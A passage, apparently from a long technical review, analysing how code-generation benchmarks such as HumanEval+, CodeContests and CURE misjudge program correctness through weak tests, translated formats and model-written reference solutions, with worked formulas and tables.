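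R scores may depend more on how programs handle input and output than scores in the other languages do. R's `print` command puts `[1]` in front of a number, which a text comparison would reject, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues count three ways to read input, only one of which works everywhere. Their training prompt for R explains how to read input and forbids `print`. Qwen3-4B's R score on the stdio benchmark fell from 10% to 3% after training in Lua and to 4% after training in Julia, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that training does not lower performance in other languages. The score could have fallen because the model became worse at handling input and output in R, but nobody has checked this.

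### Translating the tests instead

A benchmark can also cover many languages and still test functions. For MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small translators, one per language. Each converts the function's signature, the values in the assertions and the examples in the prompt, and replaces Python terms such as "list" with the target language's equivalent. The translators don't need to translate solutions, because the tested model writes them. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues did the same with HumanEval and MBPP for more than ten languages. They call the MBPP version MBXP.

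Each language's translator needs less code than the 500 lines that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues estimate. By Cassano and colleagues' count, the original translators took 43 lines for Lua, 98 for R, 125 for Julia and 479 for Swift, the longest. Choosing equivalents for Python values is the harder part. Perl has no Boolean values, so `True` becomes 1 and `False` an empty string. R has lists, which can be nested, and vectors, which can't but are far more common in real R code. The translator uses vectors where all the elements have the same type and lists elsewhere. A few problems have no good equivalent. Cassano and colleagues excluded three HumanEval problems from every language and could not translate up to five more into some typed languages.

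Keeping functions avoids the problems of reading and printing text, but the score still depends on how the problems are prepared. Cassano and colleagues measured this by changing one detail at a time and running Codex again. Switching to multi-line comments raised its pass@1 by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. Perl functions receive their arguments in a single unnamed array, and the translator normally adds lines that name each argument. Without those lines, Codex's score in Perl fell by 8 points.

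## HumanEval and CodeContests: wrong programs that pass the tests

Wrong programs can pass tests even without format conversion. Each one that passes raises pass@1, and benchmark builders who choose a model-written program as the reference because it passed the tests may choose a wrong one. Both problems depend on how often wrong programs pass, which researchers have measured mainly on HumanEval and CodeContests.

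### EvalPlus adds tests to HumanEval

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus to find how many of the programs that HumanEval accepts are wrong. The tool adds test inputs to an existing benchmark. It gives ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and some of its inputs, and prompts it to write about 30 harder ones. EvalPlus then generates around 1,000 more by making small changes to inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team also wrote checks that discard inputs the task doesn't allow.

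The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average. The HumanEval+ paper reports an average of 9.6 for the original. This is higher than Chen and colleagues' figure of 7.7, probably because four problems are each tested on more than 100 random inputs.

Only the new tests caught the mistake in one program, which was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python. Sets of very small integers often come out sorted anyway, so inputs with common elements such as 2, 3 and 4 did not expose the mistake. The new tests exposed it with an input in which both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

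Nearly all of the 26 models lost points. The table gives scores for one program per problem. Its last two columns follow from the scores if every program that passes HumanEval+ is correct:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Share of passing programs that are correct | Share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 86% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 87% | 27% |
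| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 82% | 16% |
| StarCoder-15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 86% | 7% |
| CodeGen-2B | 24.4% | 20.7% | 85% | 5% |
| InCoder-1.3B | 12.2% | 10.4% | 85% | 2% |

GPT-4's score fell the most, by 12.2 points. The abstract's figure of up to 28.9% is relative to the original score. The new tests also changed the ranking. ChatGPT had tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and led Phind-CodeLlama by 2 points, but on HumanEval+ it trailed both.

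HumanEval's tests accepted 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs, but only 3 of InCoder's 147. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes tend to show up only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's programs often fail on the first input tried.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues tried to shrink HumanEval+ while keeping its ability to catch wrong programs. They needed 11.3 tests per problem to run every branch of the reference solution, and GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on those tests. When they instead chose tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, they needed 13.8 per problem, and GPT-4's score fell to 78.7%, close to its score on the full set. High code coverage, which Cao and colleagues give as an example of a safeguard, is therefore not enough by itself.

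### Faulty solutions written by people

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so a mistake in one solution would spread to hundreds of tests. To check for mistakes, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 solutions and compared the old and new versions on the generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

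One of the ten decides whether a date is valid. To catch impossible days in the four 30-day months, it rejects a date when this condition holds:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, whatever the month. The function rejects 31 December 1999 and every other 31st. Brackets fix it:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)
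```

None of HumanEval's own tests exposed this bug, so no model had lost a point because of it. But if someone had generated more tests from the original function, every correct program would have failed on the 31st.

HumanEval+ is still in use. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) tested five OpenAI models on it to see how combinations of instructions affect their code.

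### AlphaCode's check by hand

A year before EvalPlus, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had found an even larger problem in contest datasets. They created CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, a system that writes many programs for a contest problem and submits at most ten. For each dataset they picked 50 problems that a model with 1 billion parameters had apparently solved, then read one passing program for each:

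| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests before the fixes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests as released | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

They made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, for instance by changing numbers or swapping characters, and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. If every answer is "YES", a program that always prints "YES" will pass. The fall from 62% to 4% therefore comes partly from better tests and partly from removing badly tested problems.

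The 4% is two wrong programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% of the passing programs had the right logic but were too slow for the contest. Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the large inputs that expose slow programs were mostly missing.

The number of attempts also affects these figures. The model wrote up to a million programs per CodeContests problem. If it can't solve a problem but each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 56% with 16 attempts and over 99% with 100. When a problem appears solved after a huge number of attempts, the program that passed may well be a wrong one that got lucky.

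### The chance that a passing program is correct

The 4% that Li and colleagues call a false positive rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Most later papers instead measure the share of wrong programs that pass. The two rates can differ widely. Only 2% of InCoder's wrong programs passed HumanEval, but 15% of its passing programs were wrong.

Let p be the chance that a sampled program is correct and f the chance that a wrong program passes. Assume for now that correct programs always pass. A share p of all samples are then correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass, so

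$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With f = 0.05, 1,000 samples would give these results:

| p | Correct programs, all passing | Wrong programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 49 | 29% |

The tests are equally strict in all three rows. Passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, here 20, but on a hard problem the odds start so low that a passing program is still probably wrong. It is more likely right than wrong only if p is greater than f/(1 + f), which is about 4.8% when f is 0.05.

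False positives inflate low scores more than high ones because only wrong programs can be false positives. If a fraction f of wrong programs pass the tests, a true pass@1 of p rises by (1 − p)f. With f at 5%, a true 50% would rise to 52.5% and a true 2% to 6.9%.

If correct programs pass only with probability t, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

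### New measurements of CodeContests

Li and colleagues read only programs that had passed, so they could not find correct programs that the tests rejected. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, looked for both kinds of mistake. They ran the tests on 1.72 million submissions by contestants, up to 100 correct and 100 wrong for each of 10,166 problems.

The tests for more than 4,000 of the problems rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones, so anyone who looked only at false positives would have thought the tests were excellent.

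One cause was invalid inputs. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests that Li and colleagues had generated obeyed the rules in the problem statement. For example, if a task requires a graph without cycles, a random change can add a cycle and leave the task without an answer. Thirty correct programs may still happen to print the same output for that input, while other correct programs crash or print something else. The other cause was the comparator, which accepted only one answer to problems that have several correct ones.

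For CodeContests+, a language model instead wrote three programs for each problem, one to generate inputs, one to check that the inputs are valid, and one to compare outputs. Nearly twice as many problems then had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared several sets of tests on about 11 million submissions. The last three columns below apply the formula to their rates:

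| Tests | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Chance correct at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 14.8% | 18.5% | 82% | 34% | 9% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 16.2% | 10.7% | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| HardTests | 31.9% | 10.8% | 86% | 41% | 11% |
| CodeContests-O | 10.6% | 9.1% | 91% | 52% | 17% |

These values of f come from programs that people wrote, so they may not hold for a language model's programs. In every row, though, f is well above the 5% in the earlier example.

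The 14.8% rejection rate for correct CodeContests programs looks too low compared with the earlier result. If the tests for 4,000 of 10,166 problems reject 90% of correct programs, the average rate must be at least 35%, even if the tests for the other problems reject none. Different filtering probably explains much of the gap. Cai and colleagues discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the public tests, and they found that comparators that allow several answers rejected fewer correct programs on every dataset.

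The figures for CodeContests-O somewhat overstate the quality of its tests. GPT-5 wrote the tests, was shown which programs of known correctness they misclassified, and revised them up to three times. The final measurement used the entire pool of programs, including those that had guided the revisions. Before any revision, the tests accepted 10.6% of wrong programs and rejected 14.0% of correct ones, both still lower than the rates for CodeContests.

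Adding tests can cause more correct programs to be rejected, because any added test may have a faulty input or comparator. Cai and colleagues compared the smallest version of CodeContests+, which has about 25 tests per problem, with the largest, which has about 97. The larger version accepted 10.7% of wrong programs, down from 14.0%, but rejected 16.2% of correct ones, up from 14.3%.

### Harder problems and weaker models

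The formula predicts that passing the tests is the weakest evidence of correctness when correct programs are rare. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) supports this with results broken down by difficulty. The paper introduced HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems with generated tests, and compared it with older datasets. In one comparison, three language models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces. Another used ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The true verdicts came from AtCoder's official tests and from Codeforces itself, although the researchers submitted only a sample of the models' programs to Codeforces.

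The table shows how many of the passing programs were actually correct:

| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| | HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 99.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 57.7% |
| | HardTests | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
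| People | CodeContests | 94.2% | 87.5% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| | HardTests | 93.3% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 64.2% |

On the hardest problems, nearly nine in ten of the Qwen model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong, while most of GPT-4o's programs that passed the same tests were correct. The Qwen figure is imprecise because the model seems to have written only about 20 correct programs at that level. But for every program author and both sets of tests, the share of passing programs that were correct fell as the problems got harder.

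HardTests helps much more with the models' programs than with people's. The HardTests paper points to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs but 14.9% of people's. The paper slightly misstates a related AlphaCode result. It says that 46% of the CodeContests programs that pass the tests are correct but too slow, but that figure also includes the 4% that are wrong.

### Why f varies from problem to problem

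A wrong program passes if no test triggers its mistake. If the mistake affects a share q of the possible inputs, and the n tests are independent random inputs, the chance of passing is

$$f = (1-q)^n$$

A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing 10 tests, and almost no chance of passing 764. If it fails on only one input in 10,000, it still has a 93% chance of passing all 764. So f depends on which mistakes are common for a problem and whether the tests are designed to catch them, and running many random tests may not help.

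He and colleagues give an example from AtCoder. The input is a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. Starting anywhere, you may keep moving right as long as the next square is not higher, and the task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B simulated the walk from every starting square. With random heights, most walks end after a step or two, so the program finished quickly and passed. On a row that descends all the way, it needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time.

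HardTests includes targeted inputs of this kind. When He and colleagues tested the Qwen 7B model's programs for the hardest problems using only the small inputs that GPT-4o had written directly, 8.0% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding inputs from generator programs raised this to 47.7%, and then adding the targeted inputs raised it to 55.9%.

An average f can therefore hide large differences between problems. Suppose f is 0 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, for an average of 0.05. At p = 0.02, all passing programs are correct in the first half, but only 17% are correct in the second. The CodeContests+ data files include both error rates for each problem, so researchers can see which problems have unreliable tests.

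*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models miss bugs in human-written programs much more often than they miss bugs in model-written programs.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* explains this by arguing that model-written tests check for the kinds of mistakes that models make. A value of f measured on one group of programs may therefore be wrong for another.

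Tests are also weaker when no human solution is available. For 165 AtCoder problems, He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write inputs meant to break other programs and a slow but simple program to compute the expected outputs. These tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. When the same model wrote both the inputs and the outputs directly, the tests accepted 32.5% of wrong programs and rejected 2.6% of correct ones.

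Tests that reject every wrong program in a sample may still pass other wrong programs. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming contests, combine generated inputs with inputs written by experts. They accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one in the collection used to check them. But if a problem's tests reject 100 out of 100 wrong programs, f, the share of wrong programs that pass, could still be as high as 3%. If 2% of programs are correct (p = 0.02), a passing program would then have only a 40% chance of being correct.

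### Errors that the reference's own tests cannot reveal

EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution when it asks for new inputs. Inputs chosen this way are good at exercising what the reference does, but they may miss something that only the tested program does. *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024), which presents a benchmark of 12,864 Java tasks, distinguishes omission errors, where a program fails to do something the reference does, from commission errors, where it adds behaviour the reference doesn't have, such as malicious code.

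Take the non-prime exercise from MBPP. If the reference has a special case for 2 and the tested program lacks it, a test generator that reads the reference will probably try 2 and find the omission. Now suppose the tested program is correct except for one added special case:

```python
def is_not_prime(n):
    if n == 91:
        return False
    return any(n % d == 0 for d in range(2, n))
```

This is a commission error, because 91 is 7 × 13. Nothing in the reference singles out 91, so tests generated from the reference would catch the error only by luck. A generator that reads the tested program would find the special case and test it.

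Paul and colleagues therefore used EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests for Java code, to generate two sets of tests for each task, one from the reference program and one from ChatGPT's. They removed any test that failed on the program it came from. ChatGPT's program counted as correct only if both programs passed both sets. By this standard, ChatGPT solved 75.6% of textbook tasks and 67.1% of tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

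Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, also start from the tested program. Their system looks for a weakness in a program that has passed and writes an input to break it. An input counts only if it is valid, a verified standard solution handles it correctly, and the tested program fails on it. They applied the system to about 6,000 problem-program pairs from CodeContests+ where the tests disagreed with the known verdict. Experts checked 600 of the resulting inputs and found all of them valid.

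Both methods still need a correct reference. The Stack Overflow score is the most doubtful in this respect because Paul and colleagues used answers from the site as references without testing them first.

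## CURE: model-written programs as reference answers

Wang and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, to write the reference solutions for three of CURE's five benchmarks. They accepted a program as the reference if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem. However, the HumanEval and CodeContests results show that a wrong program can also pass all the supplied tests.

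CURE's largest improvement is in unit test accuracy, the score that depends on these references. The score could be misleading if it excludes the hardest problems because they have no reference, or if it counts wrong tests as correct because the reference has the same error.

### How CURE scores a model-written test

The prompt asks the model for a test input and its output instead of a program. It suggests starting with an input the model can handle reliably, working out the output step by step, and changing the input if the output is uncertain.

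For the problem of dividing an array into three pieces, ReasonFlux-Coder-14B generated the input `2 3 4 1`. It listed the three possible divisions, with costs of 9, 7 and 6, and gave 6 as the output. This test counts as accurate when the correct program given earlier is the reference, because that program also prints 6.

CodeContests and MBPP supply the reference code for their own problems. For the other benchmarks, which the paper's appendix lists as Codeforces, "LiveCode" and LiveCodeBench, QwQ had at most three attempts to write the reference code for each problem. "LiveCode" is presumably LiveBench, since the appendix otherwise gives no source of reference code for LiveBench.

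An invalid test can still match the output of a correct reference program. The array `5 8` is too short to divide into three pieces, but the correct program still prints 13 for it. A model that proposed this input with the output 13 would get credit unless the software also checked that inputs are valid, and Wang and colleagues do not describe such a check.

### Which results depend on the reference

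Code accuracy, CURE's name for pass@1, depends only on the dataset's tests. Best-of-N accuracy also uses model-written tests, but only to choose one of the model's 16 programs, which is then checked for correctness with the dataset's tests. Replacing every QwQ reference with a different program would not change either score.

Training doesn't use reference solutions either. The references therefore affect these reported improvements differently:

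| Result | Average improvement | What decides correctness | Can QwQ's references change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code accuracy | 5.3 points | The dataset's tests | No |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 9.0 points | The dataset's tests | No |
| Unit test accuracy | 37.8 points | A reference solution | Yes, on three of five benchmarks |
| Unit test accuracy with repeated revision | 25.1 points | A reference solution | Yes, as the experiment used only LiveBench |

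In the revision experiment, the model can change a test up to three times after seeing the result of running it. In one version of the task, the model also receives the reference solution, which on LiveBench is a program written by QwQ, so it can read the code used to score its tests. If that code contains a fault, a model that traces it carefully will put the faulty output in its test and get credit. The base model has the same opportunity, so this doesn't explain the improvement by itself, but it means the score partly measures how well a model predicts what a given program will print.

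### Problems without a reference

Suppose each QwQ attempt at a problem has the same chance p of passing all the tests. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

| Chance per attempt (p) | Chance of getting a reference |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 65.7% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% |
| 0.02 | 5.9% |

Nearly all the problems without a reference will therefore be hard ones. Take a benchmark in which half the problems are easy for QwQ, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. If 90% of a model's tests are right on the easy problems and 40% on the hard ones, its true accuracy is 65%. The reported accuracy depends on what the evaluation does when all three attempts fail:

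| Treatment of problems without a reference | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 79% |
| Count all their tests as wrong | 50% |
| Obtain a correct reference some other way | 65% |

The CURE paper does not specify how CURE treats these problems. The project's README, by Wang and colleagues, explains how to run the evaluation but does not mention reference programs, and neither does the dataset card, before or after nielsr's edit. The evaluation scripts would be the best place to find out.

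The published scores make it unlikely that tests for problems without a reference counted as wrong. ReasonFlux-Coder-14B has a unit test accuracy of 82.3% on Codeforces, so at least 82.3% of the problems would need a reference under that rule. To achieve that in three attempts, QwQ would have to solve at least 44% of the problems per attempt on average, and considerably more if some problems are much harder than others. Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model from the same team, solves 28.8%.

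It seems more likely that these problems were excluded only from unit test accuracy than that they were removed from the whole benchmark, which would affect code accuracy too. Hu and colleagues later counted 467 Codeforces problems, 33 fewer than in the CURE paper, and removal could explain the difference. But QwQ would then have solved 93% of the original 500 within three attempts, which is even harder to believe.

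The number of problems left out would depend on how well QwQ did, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If its average success rate per attempt is m, the share of problems with a reference lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)³. The lower limit applies if QwQ always solves some problems and never solves the others, and the upper limit applies if it finds them all equally hard. Qwen3-4B's scores give a cautious idea of the range:

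| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B's code accuracy | Problems with a reference if QwQ did equally well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 74.5% | 75–98% |
| LiveBench | 72.5% | 73–98% |
| Codeforces | 28.8% | 29–64% |

QwQ probably did better than this, since it is much larger, but Codeforces is the benchmark where selection could matter most. Suppose that 60% of its problems had a reference and that ReasonFlux-Coder-14B's tests were right half as often on the rest. Its accuracy on all the problems would then be 66%, not 82.3%.

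Selection has less effect on the measured improvement from training, because the base and trained models are tested on the same remaining problems. If training raised accuracy by 40 points on the easy problems in the earlier example and by 30 on the hard ones, the true average gain would be 35 points. Leaving out the problems without a reference would raise the measured gain to 38.

Giving QwQ more attempts would reduce selection but add more wrong references. Suppose QwQ's programs are correct 90% of the time on half the problems and 2% of the time on the other half, and 5% of wrong programs pass the tests. With three attempts per problem, 88% of the references would be correct. With 100 attempts, almost every problem would have a reference, but only 64% of the references would be correct.

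### When the reference is wrong

Let r be the share of model-written tests for which the reference gives the right output. Among those tests, let q be the share for which the model also gives the right output. Among the rest, let c be the share for which the model gives the same wrong output as the reference. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = rq + (1-r)c$$

With r = 0.95 and q = 0.80, a model that repeats the reference's errors 2% of the time scores 76.1%, and one that repeats them half the time scores 78.5%. Both models do equally well where the reference is right, so the 2.4-point difference comes entirely from repeating the reference's errors.

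A wrong reference can also lower a score. If d is the model's true accuracy on the tests that the reference gets wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by

$$(1-r)(c-d)$$

If the model that scores 76.1% is right on 80% of those tests, its true accuracy is 80%, and the faulty references lower its score by 3.9 points. If the model that scores 78.5% is right on 20% of them, its true accuracy is 77%, and the faulty references raise its score by 1.5 points. When r is 0.95, the error cannot exceed 5 points in either direction.

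r is measured over individual inputs, so it can be much higher than the share of reference programs that are fully correct. A wrong program that has passed all the supplied tests will usually give the right output for most other inputs. If 20% of the references were faulty and each gave the wrong output for 10% of the inputs that models propose, r would be 98%. It would be lower if the models chose unusual inputs, which CURE's reward encourages because those inputs catch more wrong programs.

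The type of answer affects c. If a problem asks for YES or NO, there is only one wrong answer, so a model and the reference must agree when both are wrong on the same input. If the answer is a large number, two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same value, so agreement on a wrong value suggests a shared misunderstanding.

A similar effect occurs even when every program is correct if a problem has several right answers, because a test counts as wrong when its answer is valid but differs from the reference's. A model that tends to produce the same answer as QwQ would have an advantage even if its tests were no better.

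### Shared errors within a model family

QwQ and all the models that Wang and colleagues trained belong to the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models repeat QwQ's errors. The closest evidence on related models comes from multiple-choice questions rather than code. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models, and used the correlations to sort models into groups.

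Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a shared company or design. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on the HELM questions. If the models had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

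On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. On HELM, the increase for models from the same company was 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a reference from another company's model would not guarantee independence. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

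Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key raised the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially models from the same company. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because they lost credit whenever they were right and the key was wrong. CURE uses QwQ similarly, but the supplied tests first remove many of QwQ's wrong programs.

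If the same agreement rates held for code, there would be a small family effect. Suppose the references give a wrong output for 5% of tests. Sharing both a company and an architecture would raise agreement by about 14 points, which would add at most 0.7 points to unit test accuracy. Going from random agreement to the 42% in the Hugging Face data would add at most 1.5 points. The effect could be larger if errors that the supplied tests miss are more widely shared than ordinary ones, which is plausible because such errors often involve unusual cases that many models overlook.

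CURE's own results allow a rough check, because they include two models from outside the Qwen family. If QwQ's references strongly favoured Qwen models, those models should do better against outsiders on the benchmarks with QwQ references. The table shows the Qwen model's average lead in unit test accuracy, with a minus sign where it trails:

| Comparison | Dataset references | QwQ references |
|---|---|---|
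| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct against DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | +8.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | −13.3 points | +0.6 points |

The Qwen model does relatively worse with QwQ references in the 14B comparison and better in the 7B one. The 7B result is largely due to MBPP, where Seed-Coder leads by 24 points. These comparisons can't rule out favouritism, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways, but they show no consistent sign of a large effect.

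### The unit test scores

Training raised unit test accuracy on every benchmark for all three model sizes:

| Benchmark | Reference | 7B | 14B | 4B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dataset | 35.8% → 79.4% | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.5% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | Dataset | 26.7% → 62.6% | 43.8% → 86.0% | 43.6% → 72.2% |
| LiveBench | QwQ | 26.5% → 54.8% | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.8% → 84.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | QwQ | 28.6% → 57.7% | 35.7% → 81.4% | 50.9% → 86.8% |
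| Codeforces | QwQ | 18.9% → 45.6% | 20.7% → 82.3% | 54.1% → 65.8% |

The average of 37.8 points covers only the 7B and 14B models. The standard errors of their gains range from 0.7 to 3.8 points, so chance cannot explain the improvements. The paper's separate error analysis reports a 31.1-point gain for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench, but the scores above show a gain of 29.1 points.

Writing a correct test is often much easier than solving the problem, so the 14B model can get 82.3% of its Codeforces tests right while solving only 12.1% of the problems with a single program. In the array example, the model only had to compare three divisions of four numbers, while a program has to find the answer for any valid array within the time limit. The prompt also encourages the model to avoid inputs it cannot work out.

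The 4B reasoning model's results are further evidence that skill at solving problems and skill at writing tests can differ. After training, it solves 30.9% of the Codeforces problems, far more than the 14B model, but its tests for them are less accurate, at 65.8%. It was also trained for 50 steps instead of 350.

CodeContests is the most useful comparison for Codeforces because both consist of contest problems. The trained 14B model solves 32.1% of the CodeContests problems, but its tests are only 3.7 points more accurate there than on Codeforces. Missing references for the hardest Codeforces problems could explain the small difference. However, the 7B model's tests are 17 points more accurate on CodeContests than on Codeforces, even though its evaluation presumably used the same references. CodeContests also supplied the training problems, so both models had more practice with its style.

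Across all the benchmarks, the kind of reference doesn't consistently predict the size of the gain:

| Model | Average gain with dataset references | Average gain with QwQ references |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.8 points | 28.0 points |
| 14B | 30.5 points | 50.9 points |
| 4B reasoning model | 17.7 points | 31.8 points |

The 14B model's average gain is smaller with dataset references partly because its starting score on MBPP was already high. The gap is much smaller when results are measured as the share of wrong tests that training eliminated. That share was 69% on MBPP and 75% on CodeContests, compared with 63% on LiveBench, 71% on LiveCodeBench and 78% on Codeforces.

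CodeContests provides the best evidence that the improvement is real, because its references don't come from QwQ and its format needed no conversion. Unit test accuracy on CodeContests rose by 35.9 points for the 7B model and 42.2 for the 14B model. MBPP provides weaker evidence, because its reference functions had to be adapted to read and print text.

### How the training reward could spread an error

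The base and trained models both come from Qwen, so any similarity to QwQ that stays the same during training would have little effect on the gains. Shared errors can contribute substantially to the gains only if training makes the model repeat QwQ's mistakes more often. CURE's reward could do this, because a program also counts as correct during training if it passes all the supplied tests.

Suppose 4 of the model's 16 programs pass the supplied tests, but all 4 return the same wrong output for an empty list. All 4 will fail a new test that expects the right output, so that test's reward is minus the number of other programs that pass it. All 4 will pass a new test that expects the wrong output, and that test earns a point for each of the other 12 programs that fail it. Training then favours the faulty test. If QwQ's reference program makes the same mistake, the evaluation will count that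 test as accurate.

If only one of the 4 programs has the fault, neither test gets a positive reward, because at least one supposedly correct program fails each. The model doesn't learn the wrong answer in that case, but it may learn to avoid empty lists. Its tests could become more accurate by covering fewer of the situations in which programs go wrong.

The CodeContests tests used in training accept enough wrong programs for such cases to occur, as He and colleagues' comparison showed.

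Still, shared errors can't explain most of the gain on Codeforces. For them to produce the whole 61.6-point rise, QwQ's references would have to be wrong for at least 61.6% of tests, and training would have to take the model from never repeating those errors to always repeating them. If the references were wrong for 5% of tests, even that change would add only 5 points.

### Evidence from choosing programs

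Best-of-N accuracy rose for both the 7B and 14B models on all five benchmarks. On Codeforces, the 14B model's score rose from 12.5% to 25.9%. These scores don't use QwQ's references, so they support the claim that training improved the tests. However, the trained model also writes better programs, which would raise best-of-N accuracy even if the tests stayed the same.

Keeping the program writer fixed gives a clearer comparison. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 16 programs per problem, then chose among them with tests from either GPT-4o-mini itself or ReasonFlux-Coder-4B:

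| Benchmark | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini's tests | Accuracy with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 55.4% | 58.6% |
| MBPP | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.7% | 56.8% |
| CodeContests | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Codeforces | 13.5% | 21.2% |

The average improvement was 5.5 points. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the programs, so the improvement cannot come from the trained model writing better ones. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs, the average improvement was 1.8 points, and on CodeContests it was 1.2 points, or two or three of the 200 problems. Wang and colleagues also found that selecting programs with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests yielded better programs than selecting them with tests from Qwen3-4B, its base model, which links the benefit to training.

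Another CURE experiment trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with tests generated by ReasonFlux-Coder-4B instead of the dataset's tests. After 150 steps, code accuracy and best-of-N accuracy had improved about as much as with the dataset's tests. Training would probably not have worked this well if most of the generated tests had wrong outputs.

None of this shows exactly how accurate the unit tests are, because inaccurate tests can also help to choose good programs. A wrong test does little harm if correct and incorrect programs both fail it. Before training, 27.8% of the 14B model's tests on LiveBench counted as accurate, yet using them to choose among 16 programs raised its score from 36.4% to 51.7%. After training, 73.3% counted as accurate, but choosing among programs raised the score by less, from 47.5% to 60.2%. This may be because the trained model's programs were more alike, which would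 leave less to gain from choosing. Also, each score obtained by choosing among programs comes from a single run.

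## AutoCodeBench: expected outputs computed by a model's own program

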